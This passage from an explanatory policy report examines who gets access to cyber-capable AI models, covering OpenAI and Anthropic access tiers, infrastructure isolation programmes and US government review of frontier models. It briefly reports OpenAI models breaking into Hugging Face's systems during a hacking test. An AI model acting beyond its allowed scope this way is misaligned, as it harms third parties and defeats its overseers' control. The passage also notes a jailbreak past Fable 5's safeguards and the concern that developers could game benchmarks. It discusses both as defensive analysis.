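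The rating changed how OpenAI both developed and released Astra. On 7 August the company paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists these steps along with isolated test environments and encryption of the model's parameters.

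A separate incident caused part of the delay. During a hacking test, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its systems more secure. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Astra played no part in the break-in, but the incident showed that a model with strong hacking skills can cause damage even when no user wants it to, a risk that checking users' identities does not address.

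OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got the model first and that paying customers were to follow within days. Those first organisations had the same filters as everyone else. For advanced security work, all but a few testers had to wait for Daybreak Blue.

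When OpenAI tested Astra with Blue's looser limits, the share of proof-of-concept exploits it completed rose from 2.4% to 92%, and the share of simulated attacks it completed on behalf of a system's owner rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders go without this additional help while they wait for Blue, but an impostor who got access would gain it too.

### Anthropic's three tiers

While Glasswing was running, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level and covered only the company's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic replaced it with three tiers that differ in how far the company loosens its safeguards. The table shows these tiers alongside OpenAI's programme.

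| Tier | Models | Work it is for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | General-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, testing patches | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Specialised models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber | Advanced flaw research, exploit development, authorised attacks | Individuals and organisations |
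| Anthropic: Defense Access | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | Individuals and organisations, with no default limit on users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, up to 25 users |

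Anthropic requires more proof for higher tiers. For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its business registration details. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

The target for reviewing Red Team Access applications is two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. A company's own team of testers must show that the company has a serious security programme, for example a bug bounty that has paid outsiders for at least a year. It must also show that its testers are qualified and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with a single strong credential, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead submit several weaker proofs, including two certified testers and a recent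 client reference, so access is open to firms that would never have been on an invitation list.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what work the Red Team tier still blocks. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most grid operators need help with defence, which the first tier covers. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and attacks that take a service offline.

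Approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs separate permission, and its staff must operate the model and review everything the client receives. In October Anthropic was not yet considering products that clients could run themselves, but it has since begun accepting applications for defensive products whose users cannot instruct the model or see its raw output.

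### How far the two companies have converged

In June, Axios described the two companies as "converging" on selective access, and they have moved closer since. Each now sells the public a filtered version of its strongest model, loosens the limits for verified users, and asks for more proof as the work gets closer to a real attack. In the IAPS framework's terms, both apply Manage Access to most defenders and something close to Deny by Default to the most dangerous work.

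OpenAI began with an identity check that anyone could take and became more selective as its models improved, until only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced skills. Anthropic, by contrast, began with an invitation list for Mythos and later let people apply. Its published list of the proof it accepts from applicants comes close to the "clear, objective criteria" that OpenAI had called for in April, although Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its discretion.

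The two companies now agree that access should depend on the user and the work, and their remaining differences are mostly about offensive work. OpenAI lets approved individuals into Daybreak Red, while Anthropic reserves its two higher tiers for organisations, so an independent researcher who needs to develop exploits has a better chance with OpenAI. Anthropic may have the advantage for defensive work, because a lone open-source maintainer can use its Mythos models with loosened limits. When Astra came out, OpenAI had only planned to offer the same for that model. Anthropic also gives the US government a part in approving access to its top tier.

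Both programmes still depend on defenders who know they need a model, can apply for one and have staff to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon objected in June that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into working defences where they are needed most. A hospital needs tools that fit its equipment and people who can install a fix without interrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which services need help first, pay for tools designed for them, and send engineers to work alongside their staff.

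Both companies have since gone some way towards this. Security firms can build the two companies' models into products that hospitals and utilities already use, and OpenAI's partners include IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. The subsidy removes much of the cost of using a model, but a hospital, for example, still needs an engineer to decide whether a suggested fix is safe to install on a machine that keeps patients alive.

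## The case for isolating and hardening critical services

Even a defender with the best model may be unable to fix the flaws the model finds right away. A water company, for example, may have to wait months before it can stop its pumps to patch their controllers. Some engineers who protect such systems therefore see limits on access to models only as a temporary measure, useful until attackers have equally good ones. They think the lasting remedy is to reduce what an attacker can reach and how much harm a successful attack can do.

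Steffenson, who manages research on cyber-enabled sabotage at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, makes this case most directly in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. Steffenson argues that for three decades defenders caught up each time attackers found a new method, but only while the gap stayed small enough to close. Project Glasswing "may buy time" but does not change this, in Steffenson's view. Steffenson wants operators to stop relying on keeping up with attackers to protect their most important functions, and to redesign those functions so that even a successful attack does limited damage. The essay claims that redesign is becoming competitive with ever-rising spending on monitoring and incident response, but it gives no figures.

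*AI Attacks on OT*, by the consultant Patrick Miller, was published by Ampyx Cyber on 1 December 2026. It covers operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Miller writes that OT operators have never been able to patch within days, but they can decide whether a device is reachable from the internet. He cites a count of 134,000 industrial control hosts that are reachable this way. He also cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that current AI attack tools mostly exploit old weaknesses such as missing passwords, and that some run on cheap open models. Taking a device off the internet removes it as a target for such attacks, which holding back the strongest models does little to prevent.

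### What a hardened enclave consists of

"Hardened enclave" is not a standard term for this kind of protection, which government guidance mostly describes as isolating "vital systems". A hardened enclave keeps a whole service running and depends on trained people and procedures as well as machines. It is different from the secure enclave in a phone or laptop, which is an isolated part of a chip that protects encryption keys.

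The most detailed instructions for building a hardened enclave come from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, which published them in July with CISA and other partners. An operator first chooses the minimum set of systems that can deliver the service. It then sets a target for their output, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day, based on the needs of its most critical customers.

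Next the operator maps everything those systems depend on. Some connections are easy to find, such as a supplier's remote access or a link to a cloud service. Others go unnoticed until someone cuts them. A pump controller may look independent but check passwords against an office server, get the time from the internet, or run on a physical machine that also hosts office software. Disconnecting the office could then stop the pumps. In CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026), the head of the network security firm Elisity says that most operators cannot list the third parties they rely on. Elisity markets products to such operators, but much of the Australian guidance also covers hidden dependencies.

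The operator can then physically separate the networks, so that the vital systems share no switches, routers or computers with anything else. Isolation is the ability to disconnect these systems and keep operating. Instead of separating their networks physically, many companies divide them in software, using virtual networks on the same equipment. The Australian agency accepts this only as a temporary measure, because an intruder who takes over the shared equipment can remove the division. If distant sites have to use a telephone company's lines, the operator should treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything that crosses them with a dedicated device.

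Some information still has to leave the enclave. A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, so office staff can see how full a water tank is but cannot send a command to the pump that fills it. However, many programs wait for a reply before they send more data, and a badly installed diode that blocks the reply can disrupt the process it was meant to protect.

An enclave also needs its own user accounts, so that a password stolen from the office doesn't work inside it. It needs its own backups because an intruder may have entered before the operator disconnected. In that case, isolation leaves the intruder's malicious software inside the enclave, and the operator has to be able to rebuild the systems from copies it trusts. In the first version of its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) tells operators to keep tested offline copies of their settings,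 procedures and firmware (the software built into devices), and to work out which spare parts they need and where to store them.

Physical limits protect equipment when everything else has failed. A pressure-relief valve, for example, opens at a certain pressure whatever the controller commands.

Finally, staff have to practise for isolation, because it breaks every automated process that crosses the boundary and people must do that work by hand. The Australian agency recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since testing one alone may miss something it shares with the others. It also warns that isolated systems fall behind on patches, and that staff who carry in files on USB sticks may bring in malicious software too.

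### CI Fortify: planned disconnection

CI Fortify ("CI" stands for critical infrastructure) is the main government programme for preparing such isolation. Australia started it in October 2025 so that operators could run vital systems for three months without any outside connection and rebuild those systems completely. CISA launched an American version on 5 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) points operators in Britain and Canada to similar programmes in their own countries.

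CISA asks operators to plan for a conflict in which telephone, internet and supplier connections are unreliable and attackers already have some access to the control network. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", a looser target than Australia's three months. CISA also asks them to practise replacing systems or switching to manual control in case isolation fails.

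Under the joint guidance, a company stays connected in ordinary times and disconnects in stages as the threat grows. CISA officials told CSO Online that they were not asking for a traditional air gap, in which a system is permanently disconnected. In the guidance's example, a fictitious electricity transmission company first stops staff from reaching its control network from home, and then stops remote access from its own premises. Next, it cuts all links between the control network and its other networks. It then drops its less important links to other control networks, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step.

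Disconnecting in stages preserves the everyday benefits of a connection, but it works only if the company notices the threat in time. Ampyx Cyber cites a Microsoft report on a China-aligned group that used an AI attack tool and, in several cases, gained privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after first contact. Control networks may take longer to reach than cloud accounts, but a company that needs a meeting to approve each step could still be on the first step when the intruder arrives. It may have to skip steps or let staff on duty disconnect without asking for approval.

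Governments designed CI Fortify with hostile states in mind more than AI. Western agencies believe that a Chinese hacking group known as Volt Typhoon has prepared to sabotage infrastructure during a conflict over Taiwan. By July, the Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* also listed advanced AI among the things that make attackers more capable. The measures work the same way against either threat, because disconnecting a pump does not depend on who or what is attacking it.

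The programme is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, expects it to become a baseline that companies will find hard to ignore after an incident. According to MeriTalk, CISA has begun assessing some operators' ability to run in isolation, giving priority to infrastructure that matters for defence. A small town's water company may wait a long time for an assessment. Layoffs and forced relocations have depleted the regional offices that help with this work, though CISA has permission to hire 329 people across the agency. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reported that in September CISA also ended six other free assessments for infrastructure operators over concerns about workload.

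### Idaho's engineering approach

CI Fortify is meant to cut an attacker's path to the equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, addresses what happens if the attacker gets there anyway. The laboratory assumes that if a skilled and determined adversary targets a network, the network "can and will be penetrated".

Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* lists four phases in the method. In the first, consequence prioritisation, a team decides which events would do the most harm. In the second, system-of-systems analysis, it traces the systems that could bring those events about. The third, consequence-based targeting, is to work out how an attacker would use those systems, and the fourth, mitigations and protections, is to look for ways to prevent or limit the result. WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Security*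 (2021), written for water utilities, reduces the method to imagining the worst thing an attacker could do and adding a physical safeguard against it.

*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) includes a detailed example of a large battery made up of modules. A sensor measures a module's temperature, and a controller disconnects the module if the reading exceeds a maximum stored in the controller's memory. Engineers go through this sequence one step at a time and ask what would happen if an attacker blocked the reading, faked it, corrupted the calculation or sent a false command. For instance, an attacker who raised the stored maximum could keep an overheating module connected. A separate switch that opens at a fixed temperature would still disconnect the module.

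A safeguard like that switch works whatever model the attacker uses, and it also works against malicious software that was already in the system when the operator disconnected. But it protects only against physical harm from failures that engineers anticipated. It cannot stop someone from copying patient records or altering a bank balance.

### Estonia's Minimum Viable State

A country first has to decide which services deserve this much protection. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) propose that a state should name the few functions it cannot lose, which they call the Minimum Viable State. The ten authors come from Estonia's government, companies and universities, and include the head of its National Cyber Security Centre. Their doctrine is a proposal with no legal force.

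A function belongs in the Minimum Viable State only if it has no acceptable degraded mode and losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten life, public order, constitutional government, state authority, financial settlement or trust across the whole country. The proposal puts the control of power and water, hospital and emergency-line systems, population registers and the central bank's payment settlement in this top tier. Taxes, customs and most transport fall into a second tier, which can run in a reduced form for hours or days. The rest of the economy has to meet a basic security standard. Under the proposal, the law would cap the top tier, because defending every system equally would leave none of them well defended.

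Under the proposal, the state would keep a register for every function in the top tier, listing each dependency, its supplier and what would replace it if the supply failed. The state would also run each replacement on a published schedule, because an untested replacement would not count as a fallback.

However, several of these functions cannot run as isolated enclaves. A water pump can work without a network, but a payment system or a digital identity service exists to connect people. The doctrine hardens these services by relying on several independent versions of each, so that one successful attack cannot disable them all at once. When Estonia discovered a flaw in its ID card chips in 2017, it suspended the certificates on some 750,000 cards. According to the paper, the country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove who they were.

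The Estonian proposal is also tougher than CI Fortify. A regulator could, subject to court review, suspend an unsafe service or force it to switch to its fallback, much as an aviation authority grounds aircraft. The proposal calls for giving defenders good models as well as hardening services, so that they can use AI to sort through alerts and modernise old government software, including undocumented code.

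### "Just disconnect it"

*The Galactica option* (Sloan, 2026), a short post the writer Robin Sloan published the day after Project Glasswing began, goes further than any of these programmes and suggests that hardening defences should include disconnecting systems. The title refers to *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series in which an old warship survives an attack by machines because its computers were never networked.

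Sloan doubts that most things need to be online, including refrigerators, cars and electricity substations. In Sloan's view, many were connected because it was possible, during a fashion for "smart" devices, and the benefits often no longer justify the exposure to constant automated attack. Sloan concedes that an air gap is not foolproof, since someone carried a USB stick into an isolated Iranian centrifuge plant, but guesses that it improves a system's basic security about a thousandfold.

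The argument for disconnection is strong for a refrigerator, whose owner loses almost nothing, but weaker for a substation, because engineers use the connection to spot faults and restore power without driving there. Steffenson explicitly does not want to disconnect systems wholesale. But for an operator with no security staff, permanent disconnection has an advantage over CI Fortify's staged plan, because nobody has to detect an attack or decide when to act.

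The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) is a 100-day project for such operators, which it calls "cyber-poor", and runs until 10 December. One of its working groups starts from the rule "if you can't protect it, disconnect it", and is considering a "Day Without Internet" drill in which staff run everything by hand. It thinks these operators are unlikely to use AI-powered defences at all. If so, neither invitation lists nor verified access would help them directly.

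### A town water utility

A town's water supply shows what an enclave involves in practice. In *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, Lampe and Wright (2024) consider a station that pumps water onward through the network. The utility plans to monitor and control the pumps through a cloud service. An ordinary security review finds few problems because the supplier patches regularly, the cloud company is reputable and the traffic is encrypted.

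The engineers then assume that an attacker has defeated all of this. In the worst outcome they find, the attacker switches the pumps on and off quickly until they break, which would put the station out of action for 18 months. To prevent this, the engineers choose a timer relay, a simple device with no network connection that can enforce a pause between starts. They also reject a networked variable-speed drive. These pumps only need to be on or off, so a plain relay can control them, and an attacker on the network has one less device to manipulate.

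The supplier also offers remote control of the chlorinator, which staff have always operated by hand. That would save visits, but staff would stop looking at the chemical tank. If the screen showed a full tank when it was empty, they might not notice until the water was unsafe.

The table uses the joint guidance on isolation to extend this case to a whole utility. The last column shows what the town gives up while the enclave is disconnected.

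| Function | Inside the enclave | Outside | What is lost in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping | Local controllers, timer relays, hand switches | Cloud control service | Control from home or the office |
| Chlorination | Dosing equipment, local sensors, test kits | Supplier's remote control | Remote changes to the dose; staff test the water and check the tank themselves |
| Monitoring | Tank sensors, operators' screens at the plant | Office dashboards, fed by a one-way link | Live data in the office, if the operator cuts that link too |
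| Logins, clocks and backups | Separate accounts, a local clock, offline copies | Office login server and backups | Automatic updates |
| Power | Generator, fuel and their controls | Software that tracks electricity prices | Savings from pumping when power is cheap |
| Repairs | Spare controllers, paper manuals | Supplier's remote access | Remote diagnosis; a technician has to travel |
| Business | Nothing | Billing, email, website | Automatic transfer of meter readings to billing |

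The town keeps its water and loses mostly convenience, money and staff time. But the pumps and tanks may be kilometres from the treatment plant, and WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) warns that many utilities cannot physically isolate every site. These utilities can encrypt the links between sites, or run each site on local controls and send someone to check it.

Staffing is harder. The utility in the case study has a contract that lets it staff manual operation for up to two weeks, after which it would need emergency workers. Australia's goal is three months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an isolated utility whose local controllers still work can leave much of the pumping to them. But if an attacker has already damaged those controllers, the utility would have to rebuild them within two weeks or run out of contracted staff. Manual operation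 can work for a while. The water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, kept supplying its customers by hand after an attack in 2023, according to Water Online (2025).

A water utility also can't shrink the service it must protect as far as a power company can. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that an energy company with reduced capacity can choose to supply one customer rather than another, but that water systems are not designed to work that way. A power company's enclave might serve only a hospital and an emergency call centre. A town may have to keep most of its water network running to supply the same two buildings.

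## The dispute over who chooses which defenders get access

A water company can disconnect its own pumps without asking anyone, but someone else has to decide whether it qualifies for a restricted AI model. In April 2026 the developers made that decision alone. By the summer the US government had claimed a role in it, and some critics doubted that anyone should be choosing which defenders get access.

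### Developers, governments or the market

The case for leaving the choice to developers is that they know the model best and can act fast. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview before outsiders could use it, and it can monitor how Project Glasswing's members use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. Its first partners were already at work when it announced the project on 7 April. Eight weeks later, President Donald Trump signed an order on such models that gave officials another 60 days to design a procedure for reviewing them (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

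But developers are also businesses. Three of Glasswing's eleven launch partners, Amazon Web Services, Google and Nvidia, have computing deals with Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). This does not prove favouritism, since much of the world depends on all three companies' technology, but an outsider cannot tell whether a partner got in because of its importance or because of its business with the developer. Anthropic also sells a code-scanning tool, Claude Security, so it helps decide which rival security firms can use its strongest models. Axios points out that such firms, which once competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models.

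In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access, such as being able to vet experts and control the conditions in which they use a model. Hurel's concern is accountability: who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse a rejected applicant has. Anthropic's October rules set out criteria but leave the final decision to the company.

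The best argument for letting a government choose is that its intelligence agencies learn which power grids and hospitals hostile states are probing, so it can direct a scarce tool to where an attack is most likely. A government can also coordinate the search for flaws, so that several companies do not all scan the same popular library while nobody looks at an obscure program that runs water pumps. Unlike Anthropic, it answers to voters, who can remove it. It can also help organisations that would bring a developer little revenue. Trump's order, for example, directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

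These advantages are of little use if the government lacks the staff to act on them. CISA lost about a third of its workforce after the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Trump's next budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, though the agency has since planned to hire. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes another risk, which is that attackers have a reason to break into federal systems if those systems hold sensitive details about models and threats.

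When a model is sold in the ordinary way, nobody has to choose who gets access, because any customer can accept the terms, pay and start work. Supporters of ordinary sale can argue that every selection favours large firms, because the selector already knows them and they have staff to fill in applications. Smaller security companies would then fall behind for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, and a few developers or officials would gain power over a whole industry. OpenAI made part of this case in June, when it objected that government control of early access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warns in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting American models puts the country's lead over China at risk.

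OpenAI still limits the sale of some models. Selling a model that writes working exploits without special restrictions makes sense only if filters stop most misuse or attackers will soon have the same ability anyway. If neither is true, a criminal gang gets the model at the same time as a small security firm, and can attack while defenders are still installing patches.

### Who got in and who waited

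All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, partly because companies there make much of the world's most widely used software. A fix to Windows protects a clinic in Kenya as well as one in Ohio, if both install it. But the choice of partners also meant that American organisations were the first to learn about flaws in software used worldwide. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which summarises reporting by Rest of World, says that most governments and central banks had no access at first. On 1 June, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. Anthropic added organisations in more than 15 countries the next day.

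On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was still waiting for access to the model, although Anthropic had briefed the agency about it and other government agencies were using it. These included the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also has defensive duties. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, whose leaders were then calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and trying to make the department's suppliers drop it, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

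CISA received full access around 10 June, two months after the launch. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House. Officials had discussed having CISA coordinate the use of the model to scan federal agencies' networks, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

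It is unclear whether Anthropic or the government caused the delay, but the episode weakens the case for letting either choose who gets access. Anthropic's first list left out the agency responsible for helping American power plants and banks defend themselves, and the government did not make sure that this agency, its main civilian defender, had the tool. The NSA had access earlier, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites a Financial Times report that it was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. This is a further concern because an agency that attacks foreign networks benefits when some flaws stay open, and under Trump's order the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for the government's review.

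Chinese and Russian companies cannot join. Anthropic does not offer its models in either country, and since September 2025 its terms have barred companies majority-owned from such places, wherever they operate. The security reason is clear, since by Anthropic's account a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model in 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. But the exclusion also hurts users outside China, because Chinese manufacturers sell routers and cameras around the world and have to find the flaws in them without the strongest American models. Those manufacturers still receive fixes to open-source code, as everyone else does.

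Poorer countries face no such ban, but selection by size works against them. Anthropic estimates that an attack on most of Glasswing's second group could affect 100 million people. A country of ten million could lose its entire banking system and far fewer people would be affected. In April nobody yet knew whether the new protections would extend to the small lenders and mobile-money operators that serve poor customers, according to FinDev Gateway (2026), a site about financial services in developing countries. Many of these businesses cannot afford to build comparable defences. Patches help them where they use common commercial software, but not where they use a payment system that a local contractor wrote for one bank. Developments Today warns that countries with their own software, sometimes built to avoid depending on American companies, could fall behind for this reason.

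### What the US government did in 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under it, the NSA's director uses a classified test of a model's hacking skills to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and to work with officials on choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Officials therefore see the model before the defenders do, and a group like Glasswing could wait up to a month longer for it. If a rival developer is about to release a similar model, the delay shortens the defenders' head start.

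The government went much further on 12 June, three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the letter that RUSI quotes. The order relied on export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans.

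The government reportedly acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic repeated that perfect protection was probably impossible, and added that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than any earlier model's. The Center for AI Safety's point about easily broken safeguards supports the government's concern over Fable 5, but it does not explain why vetted defenders had to lose access to Mythos 5. Some of them had regained access by 29 June, after Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic restored both models fully on 1 July.

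OpenAI followed on 26 June, releasing GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said that the government had requested a limited preview and that it had told officials who was taking part. It called the preview a short-term step on "the strongest path to broader availability" and argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

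Later in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find and fix software flaws together. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, cited an unnamed source who expected the government to approve every partner that gets early access, including those in Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Anthropic's October rules fall between these accounts because they mention a government role only in the top tier, and most defenders would use the two tiers below it.

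On 4 August, officials presented the finished review framework to a small group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The White House does not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not define either condition. It exempts open models. During the review, a developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. If applied strictly, the limit on employees' access could also stop a developer's security team from using the model to search open-source code for flaws.

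### Whether this amounts to licensing

The June order did not create a licence, meaning a permission that the law requires before someone may do something. Section 3(c) rules out using the order's framework to set up mandatory licensing or prior approval for AI models. In July the Congressional Research Service described the order as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing, and warned that major developers might decline to take part. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have made prior approval compulsory without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

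Critics reply that the government achieved the same result through export controls, which already have a legal basis. In theory these controls affect only foreigners, but when Anthropic had to exclude every foreign national, it withdrew its models from Americans too. Developers now know that they may face export controls if they refuse a "request" to delay a launch. Lee (2026) had wondered in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but took the delay to GPT-5.6 as a sign that it was not.

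People with very different politics share this view. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-wing Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the right and notes that its author predicted this when Trump signed the order. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was heading for something more arbitrary and burdensome than its predecessor's rules.

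The critics are largely right about June and July. Two leading developers kept their newest models from the public until officials agreed to a release, and OpenAI's explanation implies that it expected more difficulty if it refused. But licensing normally comes with published standards, a written decision and a way to appeal, and none of these existed. The August framework also leaves out open models, which nobody can withdraw after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June intervention "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release, but it agreed with Anthropic that a government should be able to block unsafe models.

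Conner also accepts that a government may sometimes need to act, and that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that nobody can check. Officials could in theory give one political party early access to a model and refuse the other, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested. The administration's long feud with Anthropic makes such suspicions harder to dismiss. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

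The administration has a reason to hide its test questions, because developers could train their models to do well on them. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, warned Axios that developers might game the benchmarks. That does not explain why the administration should also hide who reviews a model, how long a decision takes or what makes someone a trusted partner. In September developers still lacked clear answers about who reviews the models and how to engage with the government, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

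The secrecy also affects competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but many smaller developers have never seen the final text. Open-source developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have the government's approval. In September, a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Selection by government, done this way, favours large firms in much the same way that supporters of open access had warned selection by developers would.

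### The "sovereignty" reply

The order of 12 June treated citizens of allied countries like everyone else outside the United States. A French bank that had built Fable 5 into its defences would have lost it overnight over a dispute it had no part in. Hurel argues that such episodes strengthen the push for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build and use AI without another country's permission.

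The European Commission has announced a package of measures to develop European AI tools and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a coalition that includes the arms makers BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Latin America and Southeast Asia have regional language models, Latam-GPT and SEA-LION. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of these projects began before June, so the American order reinforced an existing trend.

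A national model helps cyber defenders only if it is good at finding flaws, and RUSI's article acknowledges that closed models were still better at the most difficult exploitation work. A country can download an open-weight model much sooner than it can build its own, and nobody can then take it away. But attackers can download the same model, so it gives defenders no head start. A country that relies on Chinese models also replaces one foreign supplier with another, although it can keep using its existing copies if the supplier stops releasing new models.

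Legal protections give defenders limited assurance of access. The European Union's AI Act lets the bloc's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. That power has a published legal basis, unlike the classified American threshold, but it does not give a Polish hospital the right to use a model. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their cloud services. A similar promise from an AI developer would be welcome, but customers could still be without the model during the case.

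Foreign governments also do not know whether the new American framework prevents developers from sharing covered models with them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unknown in October. Until the US government settles it, a grid operator in an allied country can use the best American model it can get, but should not make its defences depend on it. Estonia's Minimum Viable State proposal would have governments keep tested replacements for their vital services. A security team could likewise keep a tested open-weight model on its own servers, which would probably find fewer flaws but would still be available after an export order.

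## Does a head start protect defenders? A game-theoretic model

People argue over who should get a restricted model first because they expect early access to protect whoever has it. Long before AI could find software flaws, economists studied how long a flaw should stay secret so that the software's maker can fix it. In July 2026, a group of computer scientists adapted that work to ask how long an AI lab should keep a new model from attackers while defenders use it.

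### The economics of disclosure deadlines

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who decides when to publish a flaw and a software maker who decides when to release a patch. The maker has little reason to hurry, because its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack. The coordinator's best deadline for publication is therefore long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to make it start work on one.

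Coordinators choose very different deadlines. The open-source security lists run by Openwall (2026) allow at most 14 days of secrecy, compared with the usual 90. A coordinator can also put pressure on a maker without publishing the details. In July 2025, according to Willis, Project Zero began a trial of announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire.

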